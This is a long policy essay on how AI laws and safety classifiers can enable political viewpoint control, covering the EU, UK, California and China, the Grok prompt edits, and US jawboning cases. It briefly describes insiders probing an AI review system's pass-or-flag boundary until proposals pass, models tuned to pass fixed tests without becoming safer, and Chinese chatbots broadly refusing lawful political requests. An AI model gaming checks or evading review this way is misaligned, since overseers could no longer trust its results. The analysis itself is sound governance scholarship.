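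Britain nearly imposed a duty on platforms over content that was legal but harmful to adults. The Online Safety Bill of March 2022 covered kinds of content that presented "a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of adults", and it defined harm as physical or psychological. It would have let a minister name priority categories by regulation. The largest platforms would have had to state in their terms of service whether they would remove such content, restrict it or leave it up, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would have held them to those terms.

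The duty did not oblige anyone to delete lawful speech. Critics, including many in the governing Conservative Party, expected platforms to delete it anyway to avoid large fines, and pointed out that a new minister could change the categories. The government dropped the duty in November 2022. The act that Parliament passed in 2023 instead requires the largest platforms to give adults tools to filter some kinds of content themselves. It keeps the duties on legal content that harms children.

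### Three answers from one chatbot

Suppose a chatbot built into a very large social network answers three users in one day. One asks how to make a dangerous virus, and the chatbot gives laboratory instructions. It falsely tells another that election officials in one city threw away ballots. For the third, it writes a sketch mocking the head of state.

Each of the four texts concerns how the company handles a kind of answer, so "yes" in the table means the regulator would have a legal ground for acting against the company. None of them gives the regulator the power to delete a single answer.

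| | Virus synthesis route | False claim about ballots | Satire of the head of state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Only if the developer broke its own safety framework or failed to report resulting harm | No | No |
| EU AI Act and code | Yes, as a listed risk | Only as part of a wider risk, such as large-scale manipulation | Only by stretching "manipulation" |
| DSA Article 34 | Yes, as a risk to public security | Yes | Arguable, because "civic discourse" has no definition |
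| British duty (dropped) | Yes, if the platform broke its own terms | Doubtful, since the harm had to be physical or psychological | Only if a category such as abuse covered it |

In California, only the Attorney General can sue, for at most $1 million per violation. The grounds are a missing document, an unreported incident, a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or a breach of the developer's own published safety framework. The synthesis route could therefore lead to a suit if the framework promised to block it, or if someone used it and the developer failed to report the harm. The definition of catastrophic risk excludes a route that repeats a published paper. It also excludes the claim about ballots, even if the claim sets off a riot that kills 60 people, because the model did none of the three things the definition lists.

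SB 53 still leaves room for politicized enforcement. If a company criticizes the governor, a hostile Attorney General could sue it over an optimistic statement about safety and ignore similar statements from friendlier companies. The act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, but the company might have to go to court to rely on the exemption.

Under the AI Act, the false claim is not a systemic risk by itself, because a much weaker model could write the same sentence. The Commission would need to show a risk that depends on advanced capabilities, such as the ability to tailor false claims to millions of voters. But because the code mentions false content and democratic processes, officials could ask a company why it left election falsehoods out of its risk assessment, and a cautious company would include them. The satire would qualify only if ridicule counted as a distortion of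 beliefs. EU judges would probably reject that reading, but a company has to decide how its classifier treats jokes about presidents long before a case reaches court.

The DSA gives officials the most discretion. They can easily connect a false claim about ballots to electoral processes, which the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) specifically cover. The example stipulates that the ballot claim is false, but in practice someone has to decide, and Curl and Rozenshtein consider it extraordinarily difficult to define "false" or "misleading" objectively and apolitically. When the claim concerns the conduct of election officials, the government may be judging an accusation against itself.

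The meaning of "civic discourse" is even less settled. *Identifying, analysing, assessing and mitigating potential negative effects on civic discourse*, a paper by the European civil liberties group Liberties, proposed a reading of the clause to influence the Commission's guidance. An official could argue that constant mockery of the head of state degrades public debate. The platform could answer that Article 34 also requires it to avoid harming freedom of expression. Because the two clauses conflict, the outcome depends largely on who enforces them.

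Some rules are explicit about opinions, such as China's requirement that chatbots uphold "core socialist values" and the US purchasing rules on "ideological neutrality".

### Ways to narrow the purpose

Defining harm by physical damage limits viewpoint control because officials can count deaths and dollar losses without taking a political side. Defining it by capability gives less protection than it appears to. The EU code's list of dangerous capabilities includes help with weapons, but also the capability "to manipulate, persuade, or deceive", and persuasion is a normal part of political campaigning. A capability-based definition protects speech only if it ties each capability to a physical result, like building a weapon.

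Legislators can also require a closer link between the developer's conduct and the harm. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* contrasts the California act's "foreseeable and material risk" with New York's RAISE Act, then a bill, which required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. The New York wording would have left officials less room for speculation, because few of the many remote harms that are foreseeable are also probable.

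A closed list helps if its entries are clear and it is hard to extend. SB 53 requires a state department to recommend yearly updates to the definitions that determine which models and companies the act covers, but not to the definition of "catastrophic risk", and any change needs a vote of the legislature. Under the British bill, a minister could have added a category by regulation, a much simpler procedure. The EU code's list only appears closed, because it combines four fixed entries with a duty to look for more.

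Another approach is to regulate the developer instead of what its models write. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, a Carnegie Endowment paper, propose that frontier AI law should cover companies above a certain size, measured for example by their annual spending on AI research. They expect this threshold to cover five to ten firms in the United States. Many of the rules would concern a company's procedures, such as how it watches for sabotage by its own staff.

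Ball and Ramakrishnan object mainly to laws that apply above a threshold of training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, set the threshold at 10^26 operations. That same month, OpenAI released o1, which improves when it has more time to reason about a question, and a smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, and they think it almost certainly fell below the threshold. Training compute is also hard to count, since a law has to say whether to include restarted training runs and computer-generated training data. SB 53 uses the same threshold, but its heaviest duties apply only to companies that also have annual revenue above $500 million.

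A compute threshold also gives officials a reason to inspect a company's training records in case it is evading regulation by staying just below the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan treat such inspections as a waste of effort, but the inspections also allow politicized enforcement because officials choose whom to inspect. A threshold based on spending leaves officials less to investigate.

The paper presents the proposal as a response to fast technical change, not as a protection for speech. It would partly help limit viewpoint control, since a rule about guarding a model against theft has no bearing on opinions. But Article 34 of the DSA also singles out large companies and regulates their procedures, and it covers civic discourse. Requiring a company to have a procedure for reducing harm to public debate indirectly regulates speech, so regulating procedures protects speech only if the purpose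 is also narrow.

SB 53 has a narrow purpose and lets developers write their own procedures, so state officials cannot insert political opinions into them. The act is weaker against industry capture because it lists the topics a developer's framework must cover but lets the developer decide how strict to make it. A developer can therefore reduce its risk of a breach by promising little.

Legislators could also forbid officials to use a power because of the opinions a system expresses. None of the four texts contains such a ban. The closest provision, a British one that survived into the 2023 act, requires the largest platforms to apply their moderation systems in the same way to "a wide diversity of political opinion", but it does not bind the minister or Ofcom.

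American broadcasting law shows how a general ban on censorship can fall short. The Communications Act of 1934 denies the Federal Communications Commission any "power of censorship". But in *FCC v. Pacifica Foundation* (1978), the Supreme Court allowed the commission to reprimand a radio station for an afternoon broadcast of a comedian's profane monologue. The Court read the ban as stopping the agency from editing programs in advance, but not from acting against them afterwards. A ban on viewpoint control in an AI law would therefore need to name the acts it forbids, including delays, investigations, refusals and fines.

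Such a ban would also need to address how to prove a political motive, since officials rarely write one down. Under SB 53's whistleblower protections, once an employee shows that reporting a danger contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way regardless. A licensing law could shift the burden of proof to the regulator in the same way. Once Larch showed that the Office had let four others add a missing signature, the Office would have to prove that the founder's criticism of the minister played no part in its decision.

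### The case for a broader definition

California's definition counts harm one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up gradually. A system that shifted ten million votes through small nudges, injuring no one, would fall outside the law. The strongest reason for a broader definition is that losing fair elections may be as bad as a physical disaster and harder to reverse, because the winners can then weaken the courts and newspapers that protect everyone else's speech. Romania's constitutional court took the danger seriously enough to annul the first round of the November 2024 presidential election after intelligence reports of a coordinated campaign on TikTok.

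There is less evidence that a broad oversight power prevents this. DSA Observatory's *How has the DSA performed in protecting election integrity?* reviewed that election and the 2025 votes in Germany and Poland, and found a "sobering picture" of the Act's effectiveness. The system depends on platforms assessing themselves. This record is poor support for accepting the added risk to speech, though it does not prove that broad definitions are useless, because weak enforcement may explain the results.

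A law can also address manipulation based on the technique used. Article 5 of the AI Act separately bans AI practices that use manipulative techniques to distort people's behavior in ways that cause significant harm, even when nobody intended to manipulate. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the threshold is high and includes some highly subjective elements, so the ban may catch few cases and require officials to make judgment calls in those.

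Some deceptive techniques are easier to define. Officials can prove that a network of accounts is fake, that a chatbot posed as a human, or that a message gave voters the wrong polling date, all without deciding which party is right. The US Supreme Court remarked in 2018 that states may prohibit messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures. Rules of this kind would not cover satire, and usually would not cover claims about ballots. They would also miss an AI system that identifies itself honestly and persuades millions of people with true but one-sided statements. A rule against such a system would be hard to write without also covering ordinary campaigning. If the law starts with a narrow definition, any extension at least needs a public vote.

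### Precise rules in a successor's hands

A law can precisely limit the grounds on which officials may act. It can also set precise procedures, with fixed criteria, standard forms and a record of every decision. Peterson (2026), in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*, argues that precise procedures can eventually help an official who wants to abuse them. The paper formally models governments that use AI to make their own administrative decisions. It does not model the regulation of AI companies, so applying it to oversight powers is an inference.

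The model has three stages.

1. A government sets safeguards through statutes, staffing and long-term investment.
2. Under pressure to save money and time, institutions adopt AI-assisted review. They choose its scale (x), meaning how much official activity goes through it, and its codification (s), meaning how far they standardize the criteria.
3. A new executive inherits the system. It may be democratic, or it may be an autocrat who wants to weaken the checks on executive power.

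The autocrat can break the law openly, and succeeds with a probability that Peterson calls F₀. Good records reduce F₀ because they expose violations. The autocrat can also work through actions whose legality is disputed. The review system gives each proposed action a pass or a flag, so an insider can submit a proposal, see the flag, reword the proposal and try again until it passes. Peterson calls the boundary between passing and flagged actions the "alignment surface". A more stable boundary makes each attempt more informative. The probability that this quieter method succeeds is

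p = 1 − exp(−(μ₀ + ηxs))

Here μ₀ is the vulnerability that exists even without a fully standardized system, and η is the extra vulnerability from doing more work under standard criteria. Stronger safeguards reduce both.

Choosing the highest acceptable value of p and solving for scale gives the threshold. For example, with invented values of μ₀ = 0.05 and η = 0.5 and a 20% limit on p, the sum in the inner brackets must stay below −ln(0.8), or about 0.22. The government can then put about 69% of its work through the system before crossing the limit if codification is 0.5, but only about 38% if codification is 0.9. Safeguards that halve η would raise the 38% to about 77%.

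As an agency expands its system, it tends to settle more cases by fixed criteria, because human reviewers can check only a limited number of uncertain cases.

Codification makes open abuse harder and quiet abuse easier, so it can lower total risk at first and raise it later. The first written criteria and records expose blatant violations. Later rounds expose fewer new ones but still give insiders useful feedback. Further codification raises total risk once its contribution to quiet abuse, (1 − F₀)ηx, exceeds the remaining reduction in F₀. The vulnerability can also outlast the pressure that created it, because a large system is costly to rebuild and later governments may repair only part of it.

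The model is not fitted to data, so these results depend on its assumptions. One important assumption is that clearer rules do little to shrink the area of disputed legality. Peterson relaxes this in an appendix and finds that the reversal can disappear if the disputed area shrinks fast enough. The two kinds of precision therefore have different effects. A narrow purpose, like the one in SB 53, shrinks the disputed area, while a standardized procedure alone lets an insider learn how to work within it.

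In Peterson's model, record-keeping that lets outsiders check decisions only reduces risk, while standardizing the pass-or-flag boundary only increases it. The recommended safeguards limit how many versions an official can submit, keep the people who evaluate proposals apart from those who carry them out, and speed up appeals.

By this argument, a hostile director of the Model Safety Office could study years of recorded decisions, learn which reasons for refusal survive an appeal, and write Larch's refusal to match. In a less standardized office, the director would have to guess and would need many examiners to cooperate, any of whom might object or talk to a journalist. An important difference from Peterson's setting is that regulated companies learn too, so Meridian's engineers could tune a model to pass a fixed test without making it safer.

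Loosening the criteria would also make abuse harder to prove, a drawback that matters more in licensing than in the model. Larch could show unequal treatment only because the Office required the same signature from every applicant. If each examiner applied different standards, the director would find it harder to plan an abuse, but Larch would have weaker evidence of one.

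## How AI safety classifiers can be turned to political censorship

A narrow law limits the grounds on which officials can act, but what a chatbot refuses also depends on definitions in the developer's software. A content classifier that blocks questions about nerve gas can just as easily block jokes about the president. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call the methods developers use to make models behave safely "purpose-agnostic tools" and argue that censors can use all of them. They do not want safety research to stop, because models without safeguards also hurt people.

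### From a written policy to a blocked message

Suppose a developer has a classifier that blocks help with biological weapons, and someone with influence over the company wants it to block insults to the head of state as well.

| Stage | Who decides | What the new category takes |
|---|---|---|
| Written policy | Executives and lawyers, sometimes on a regulator's orders | One sentence |
| Categories | Policy staff | One more entry with a short definition |
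| Labeled examples | Annotators following company instructions | A few thousand messages marked as insulting or not |
| Trained model | Engineers | A training run, usually a small one |
| Threshold | Engineers and product managers | One number |
| Action | Product managers and lawyers | A setting: refuse, log the message, suspend the user or report them |
| Appeal | A complaints team, if there is one | Nothing |

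Labeling takes the most work, but an annotator who spends 30 seconds on each of 5,000 messages finishes in about 42 hours. Language models can also write and label the examples. Some classifiers, such as Meta's Llama Guard, read the category definitions as part of their input, so an engineer can add a category by editing text, without retraining. The company already paid for the expensive parts, such as the software that checks every message, when it built the weapons filter. Existing infrastructure also helped the film studios when they asked a court to extend Cleanfeed.

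The threshold is the part of the system that outsiders can see least. If a classifier scores messages from 0 to 1 and the company lowers the cutoff from 0.9 to 0.6, the system blocks more messages of every kind, including innocent ones, while the written policy stays the same. The choice of action matters most to the user, since a report to the police may harm them much more than a refusal to answer. An appeal helps only people who know that the system acted against them and can guess why.

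A Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysis describes an "authoritarian data problem" in which the more tightly a state represses speech, the fewer examples of dissent it has for training its filters. Citizens also censor themselves and adapt how they write. A political classifier in such a country will therefore miss some criticism, but it can still block a great deal.

### What small error rates do at scale

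A chatbot service might handle 100 million messages a day, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 95% of the harmful messages and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would produce 950 correct flags and about 100,000 false ones each day, so fewer than one flag in a hundred would be correct. At 30 seconds per flag, reviewing them all would take about 105 people working eight-hour days.

A classifier for a vaguer political category would make more errors. With a 1% error rate and the same number of real violations, it would wrongly flag about a million messages a day, and checking them would take more than a thousand reviewers. Even 1% is optimistic. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* describes a classifier that distinguished censored from uncensored Chinese text with 91% accuracy. That figure comes from a test set and counts both false flags and missed cases, so it does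 not directly give the rate of false flags on live traffic.

Companies can reduce false flags with a second, slower check. If it clears 99% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones, about 1,000 false flags remain alongside 900 true ones. This works for biological weapons because reviewers can agree on whether a message asks for laboratory steps. But reviewers have no agreed answer for a category such as "undermining social stability", so a second check mostly repeats the first one's judgment.

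Wrong refusals also do a censor little harm. A company may lose its licence if it lets an insult through, but a user who gets no answer usually goes away, so the company has a reason to set a low threshold for refusing. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, asked the Chinese model DeepSeek for travel advice about the Mutianyu section of the Great Wall, and it refused. They suspect the cause was a nearby rock inscription praising Mao Zedong.

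### Where the control sits

Developers can restrict a chatbot in three ways. They can filter the data it learns from, adjust the model afterwards using human ratings and written guidelines (post-training), or run a classifier alongside it. The first five rows below give Ball and Hackemann's ratings, and the last row is an inference from documented cases.

| | Filtering training data | Post-training | Run-time filters and instructions |
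|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The whole training process | The model's weights (its internal numbers) | The running service |
| Computing cost | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |
| Visibility to outsiders | Very low, since the model just lacks the information | Partial, since users see refusals but not their cause | Sometimes high, since users may see the block happen |

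Political censorship is most visible in run-time filters. *Financial Times* journalists watched the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of President Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) audited DeepSeek by asking it to comment on 646 sensitive topics through its programming interface, which sometimes returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer.

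*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research showing that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persists across languages and passes to smaller models trained on R1's answers. Because these restrictions come from training, a company abroad that downloads one of these models still gets some of them, even without using DeepSeek's servers.

Training data can carry political influence even when the developer never chose it. Fortune (2026) describes research that found more than three million Chinese-language documents with wording that overlaps with state-coordinated media in CulturaX, an open dataset for training models. It also reports evidence of effects on Western chatbots. Neither that research nor a related study showed that Beijing deliberately manipulated the Western companies.

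Run-time control is the obvious choice for an official or owner in a hurry, because it is quick, cheap and easy to reverse if someone notices. Post-training is better suited to making the restriction last.

### China's rules for chatbots

In China, the state sets content rules that AI companies must enforce. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image, or undermines national unity and social stability. Services able to influence public opinion or mobilize people must pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. By November 2025, 611 services and 306 apps had registered, according to *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* from CEIAS, a European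 think tank on Asia.

To register, companies had to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 questions to test whether a model's answers were safe, according to a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* report quoted in Axios' *Censorship slows China's AI advances* (2024). They also had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that the model would refuse, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, drawing on the same report, adds that a service must cut off a user after three improper questions in a row or five in a day.

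The current technical standard is the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in force since 1 November 2025. (The Chinese word in its title, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security".) It lists 31 risks. The first group covers violations of socialist core values and includes harming the national image, "false and harmful information" and, as a catch-all, any other content that laws and regulations prohibit. Companies need:

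- at least 10,000 blocked keywords, with updates every week
- at least 2,000 test questions covering all 31 risks, with monthly updates
- at least 500 questions the model should refuse and 500 it should answer, also with monthly updates

The model must refuse at least 95% of the first 500 questions and no more than 5% of the second 500. The second set includes questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs, so a chatbot that avoids politics altogether would fail. Companies must therefore suppress some opinions and also provide acceptable answers on the same subjects, which is a form of viewpoint control.

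Biological weapons are not listed separately among the 31 risks. An earlier technical document included a passage telling developers to pay attention to models that could help create such weapons or copy themselves. A 2024 draft of the standard dropped that passage, according to Bit Wise's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* in the ChinaTalk newsletter. The draft's keyword lists covered only politics and discrimination, and the final version sets the same minimum.

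The standard is formally a recommendation, and companies run its tests themselves, but Bit Wise reports that regulators also test each model before release and that provincial offices often demand more than the standard requires. NetEase, a Chinese company that sells compliance services, advises developers to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 test questions and aim for a 97% refusal rate. This probably explains part of the gap between the standard's 2,000 questions and the newspaper's 20,000 or more. Companies file their keyword lists and test questions with the regulator, so the state can inspect each blocklist, but users cannot.

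The drafting bodies included Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. This list alone does not prove industry capture under Carpenter and Moss's three-part standard, and the political categories seem to serve the state's interest more than the companies'.

Chinese enforcement mixes ordinary safety with political censorship. Pan and Xu report that in a 2025 campaign, companies including the security firm 360 improved their language-recognition models to block "politically sensitive and pornographic content" more accurately, so the same upgrade served both purposes. In September 2026, *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reported that a new campaign had removed more than 5.61 million items, and that Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot had tightened their review of training data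 and answers. It listed the targets as false information, violent or vulgar material, impersonation and harm to minors. Most governments would recognize these as legitimate concerns, but "false information" could also cover political speech. Semafor's *Chinese authorities debate how much they should censor AI* (2025) reports that some officials fear too much regulation will hold the country back in AI.

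### What researchers have measured

Pan and Xu asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics, in up to 100 separate conversations per model. When asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the questions, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The non-Chinese models refused between 0% and 2.8%. One Chinese model falsely described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the non-Chinese models, though two Chinese models did about as well as the non-Chinese ones.

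Poor technology or Chinese training data might explain some of the gap. But the gap shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, and it was much larger than the difference between asking a model in Chinese and in English. ChatGLM, which refused least, was also the only Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 measures took effect. Pan and Xu caution that these findings don't prove that regulation caused the refusals. Regulation is still the most plausible main cause, since the rules order companies to build such refusals.

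A newer experiment, *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), isolates the political content more cleanly. The researchers wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the place names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models refused 86% of the requests set in China, 24% of the same requests set in a foreign democracy, and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi, for example, gave a detailed plan for a petition in a Canadian city but referred the user to official channels for Chinese cities. American models also treated the settings differently, refusing 23% of the requests set in China and none of those set in the foreign democracy.

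The Chinese models also refused 54% of requests to organize people in support of the government, compared with 24% of requests merely to express support. Earlier studies of Chinese social media had found that censors often tolerated criticism and concentrated on posts that could bring people together. The models were less selective, refusing 42% of requests that criticized the government without organizing anyone. Yet when asked to classify such criticism, three of the four models correctly labeled it non-mobilizing 95% of the time. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may refuse broadly because wrongly answering a request has worse consequences for them than wrongly refusing one, though they cannot rule out that the refusals come from training data or spill over from other safety training.

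Counting refusals also misses part of the censorship. In English, the Chinese models mostly refused outright, and 2% of their political answers were evasions, such as directing the user to official channels. In Chinese, 23% were evasions. Someone can find and count deleted posts on a social network, but a refusal or evasion is visible only to the person who asked.

### A private owner: Grok in 2025

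A company can censor or politically steer a chatbot without government involvement. In 2025 Elon Musk, whose company xAI runs the chatbot Grok, announced that he would "fix" answers he disagreed with, on subjects such as birth rates, left-wing violence and non-binary genders. Grok's tone soon shifted. Ball and Hackemann, drawing on press reports, attribute the shift to changes in its system prompt, the hidden instructions a company places before each conversation.

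Grok also promoted claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa. Ball and Hackemann consider this deliberate, while xAI blamed an unauthorized change to the prompt. Either way, someone inside the company redirected a widely used chatbot by editing a few lines of text. The method was crude, and the public noticed at once when Grok, instructed to be more "politically incorrect", praised Hitler and denied Holocaust death tolls. The same change made gradually in post-training would have been much harder for outsiders to detect.

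### Testing the safeguards

If the list of categories were closed and published, anyone who wanted a new category would have to add it openly. China's standard shows that publication alone does little. Anyone can read its 31 risks, but a catch-all entry lets the list cover new content without an amendment, and the keywords used to enforce it are secret. A useful list would have concrete entries, no catch-all, and published definitions, though a company could withhold examples that would help someone build a weapon. Even then, staff could misapply a category, for example by classifying an insult to the president as harassment.

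A public log of changes would record who altered a category, threshold or system prompt, when, and at whose request. xAI put part of this idea into practice after the South Africa episode, when it began publishing Grok's system prompts. Outsiders could later read the "politically incorrect" instruction, which made the cause easier to find, but publication did not prevent the harm. A log also works best for run-time controls, because a change made through post-training does not appear as readable text.

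Separating duties helps only if the people answer to different bosses. The Chinese standard forbids the same person to label and review data for the same task. This catches careless labeling, but both people follow the same political instructions. It is more useful to separate whoever writes the categories from whoever runs the filter, and to let each refuse the other. Inside one company, an owner like Musk can overrule both, so at least one of them has to be outside it. The Internet Watch Foundation was the outside party for Cleanfeed, but the film studios' case showed that whoever runs the filter also needs a legal limit.

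With outside sampling, independent reviewers draw blocked messages at random and check whether each one fits the published list. If a hidden political category accounts for one in every thousand blocks, a sample of 1,000 has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, and a sample of 5,000 has a 99% chance. The company must supply an honest sample and remove users' identities, and a sample of blocks cannot reveal evasive answers. Paired tests, like those of Liu and colleagues, can detect such answers. A tester can request the same satire of leaders from two parties and compare the results without the company's cooperation. Ball and Hackemann want standard tests of this kind for many countries, since existing ones mostly concern China or a left-right scale. Paired testing depends less than the other safeguards on the goodwill of whoever controls the filter, although a company may learn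 to recognize the tests.

Limits on reporting users to the state matter because most flagged messages can be innocent. If the service in the earlier example reported every flagged message, it would report about 100,000 innocent messages and 950 harmful ones each day. A sensible rule would allow reports only for imminent physical danger, after a person has read the message, and require a court order for everything else. The rule should also cover stored records, which officials can demand later. China's standard requires models that run on a user's own device to keep safety logs and be able to upload or export them. Short storage periods limit what officials can obtain, but make it harder to spot someone who repeatedly tries to get help with a weapon.

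Competition protects users from a censored chatbot only when rival companies are free to follow different rules. Grok's users could leave for a rival, but switching helps little in China, because all 611 registered services have to refuse the same things and the state blocks Western chatbots. Ball and Hackemann point out that even elsewhere, a handful of companies in the United States and China dominate the market, and they may apply the strictest country's rules to everyone to avoid the cost of regional versions.

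### Simpler tools and independent courts

A government that wants to censor AI can just ban the models it dislikes. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, and it censored the internet long before anyone built a safety classifier for a chatbot. Ball and Hackemann raise this objection to their own argument, and it is a serious one, because China's political controls did not come from Western safety research and would remain if that research were abandoned.

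The objection is weaker for a government that wants to censor a little without appearing to. Everyone notices a ban, and it deprives the country of the technology, whereas adding a category to the safety classifier leaves the chatbot working for nearly every purpose. The Carnegie Endowment analysis also points out that automated systems can suppress material before it appears, while older censorship often deleted it after people had seen it.

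Constitutions and independent courts may not be enough to prevent such abuse in democracies. Ball and Hackemann accept that the US constitution would probably stop the government from ordering political censorship of AI, but say it might protect a private owner who does the same thing. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared six AI systems used for surveillance, policing and military purposes in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They expected large differences between types of government but found many of the same weaknesses, including gaps in regulation, staff who bypassed human oversight, and "symbolic safeguards" that nobody enforced.

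The comparison shows that democracies can run such systems with weak day-to-day checks. It cannot show that courts fail, because none of the six systems is a chatbot filter and the comparison does not measure how often courts stepped in. Courts also depend on someone bringing a case. The owners of Russia's blocked news sites knew they had been blocked, but a user who gets a vague answer from a chatbot may have no refusal to show a judge.

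## Pressure through threats, investigations and contracts

Suppose the Model Safety Office's law covers only biological weapons, and the office must publish reasons for every refusal. Larch's chatbot tells users that last year's referendum was unfair. The minister calls Larch's founder to say that the licence application is going well and that the government will soon choose a chatbot for its schools, then brings up the referendum answer. Larch rewrites the answer that evening and gets its licence on time.

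This is informal pressure, also called jawboning, in which officials use threats or favors instead of a formal order to get a private company to act. The minister has achieved viewpoint control without triggering the safeguards on the licensing power. The Office did not refuse anything, so it has no reasons to publish and Larch has no decision to appeal. The users do not know that they have lost something.

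Pressure works because a large company nearly always wants something from the state, such as a contract or approval for a merger. A company also loses little by giving in when the speech is someone else's or is one chatbot answer among millions. But officials have good reasons to talk to companies, for example to warn them that a foreign intelligence service is running fake accounts, so a ban on all contact would do harm.

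### Where persuasion becomes coercion

US courts allow the government to persuade a company but not to coerce it. The distinction goes back to *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963), which the Congressional Research Service's *Government Coercion of Private Speech* (2024) summarizes. A Rhode Island commission sent book distributors lists of titles that it considered objectionable for minors, reminded them that it could recommend prosecutions, and passed the lists to the police, who followed up with the distributors. Although the commission could not punish anyone itself, the Supreme Court found that this was an unconstitutional "system of informal censorship".

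The current test comes from the Supreme Court's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo headed the New York department that supervises banks and insurers. In 2017 she began investigating Carry Guard, an insurance policy endorsed by the National Rifle Association (NRA), the main US gun-rights group. The policy covered some intentional criminal acts, which New York law does not allow insurers to cover. In February 2018, soon after a gunman killed seventeen people at a Florida school, she met executives of the insurance market Lloyd's. The NRA alleged that she told them her department would care less about unrelated violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and that Lloyd's agreed. That April she sent letters encouraging banks and insurers to review the "reputational risks" of dealing with the NRA.

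All nine justices agreed that these allegations, if true, described a violation of the First Amendment. A plaintiff must show conduct that someone could reasonably understand, in context, as a threat of government action meant to punish or suppress speech. Lower courts had been looking at four factors:

- the official's choice of words and tone
- whether the official has regulatory authority over the recipient
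- whether the recipient took the message as a threat
- whether the official mentioned bad consequences

The Court called these helpful guideposts but did not make them a checklist. It gave particular weight to authority, because a company is less likely to ignore someone who can fine it.

Under the ruling, an offer of leniency can be as coercive as a threat, so the minister's hint about schools could count against the government. Real violations, such as Larch's missing signature, are also no defense for coercion. The insurers admitted breaking New York law, and Vullo could pursue them for it, but she could not use those cases to punish the NRA for its opinions.

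### Pressure on platforms under Biden

The Court heard Vullo's case on the same day as the leading complaint from the right about informal pressure. In the latter, Missouri, Louisiana and five social media users, including three doctors, claimed that the Biden administration had pushed platforms into suppressing lawful posts about COVID-19 and elections.

The Supreme Court's opinion in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024) records how White House staff pressed Facebook for months in 2021 to act against vaccine misinformation. One official, annoyed that a post was still up, complained that "last time we did this dance, it ended in an insurrection." Another wrote, "Internally we have been considering our options on what to do about it." White House spokespeople also publicly raised the possibility of changing antitrust law and Section 230, the statute that shields platforms from liability for what users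 post.

Other contacts were milder. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) flagged example posts and often answered fact-checking questions from the platforms. The cybersecurity agency CISA forwarded reports of false election claims, usually with a note that it would neither reward nor punish a platform for its decision.

A district judge barred officials across several agencies from urging platforms to remove protected speech, and an appeals court upheld a narrower version of the order. In June 2024 the Supreme Court reversed, 6–3, without deciding whether the pressure was lawful. It held that no plaintiff had standing to sue, which requires an injury that the defendant caused and that a ruling could fix. Because the plaintiffs wanted to stop future pressure, they had to show a substantial risk that a platform would soon restrict at least one of them in response to one of the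 officials.

The plaintiffs could not link the platforms' restrictions to pressure from officials. The doctors complained of restrictions by Twitter and LinkedIn, but the White House messages they cited went to Facebook. Platforms had removed similar posts before the officials got involved, and Facebook announced its longer list of banned COVID-19 claims before White House staff began contacting it. Jill Hines, a health activist, had the best evidence, but Facebook had started restricting her before nearly all of the contacts, which had died down by the time she sued in 2022. A court order against the officials would also not have made Facebook drop its rules.

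Conservatives criticized the ruling. Fitzhenry and von Spakovsky (2024), in *Americans’ Right to Speak Suffers a Body Blow From Supreme Court*, described the administration's conduct as "coordinated censorship" of dissent. Sperry (2024), in *What Does Murthy v Missouri Mean for Online Speech?*, objected more specifically that nobody may now be able to challenge such pressure unless the platforms themselves sue. Platforms seldom will, for the same reasons that they gave in to the pressure. The privacy group EPIC, in *SCOTUS Finds No Standing for Plaintiffs in Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), instead welcomed the freedom the ruling gave officials to share information about misinformation campaigns.

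Sperry's objection is hard to answer because the rule requires users to prove what happened inside a company and a government office, and neither has much reason to tell them. The broader claim of coordinated censorship goes further than the evidence, since the justices found that platforms often used their own judgment and several times told the White House that a flagged post broke no rule. Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Facebook's parent company Meta, supported parts of both accounts in an August 2024 letter to Congress. He wrote that senior officials had repeatedly pressured Meta to remove COVID-19 content, including humor and satire, but that Meta had made the removal decisions itself.

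### Buying only "unbiased" AI

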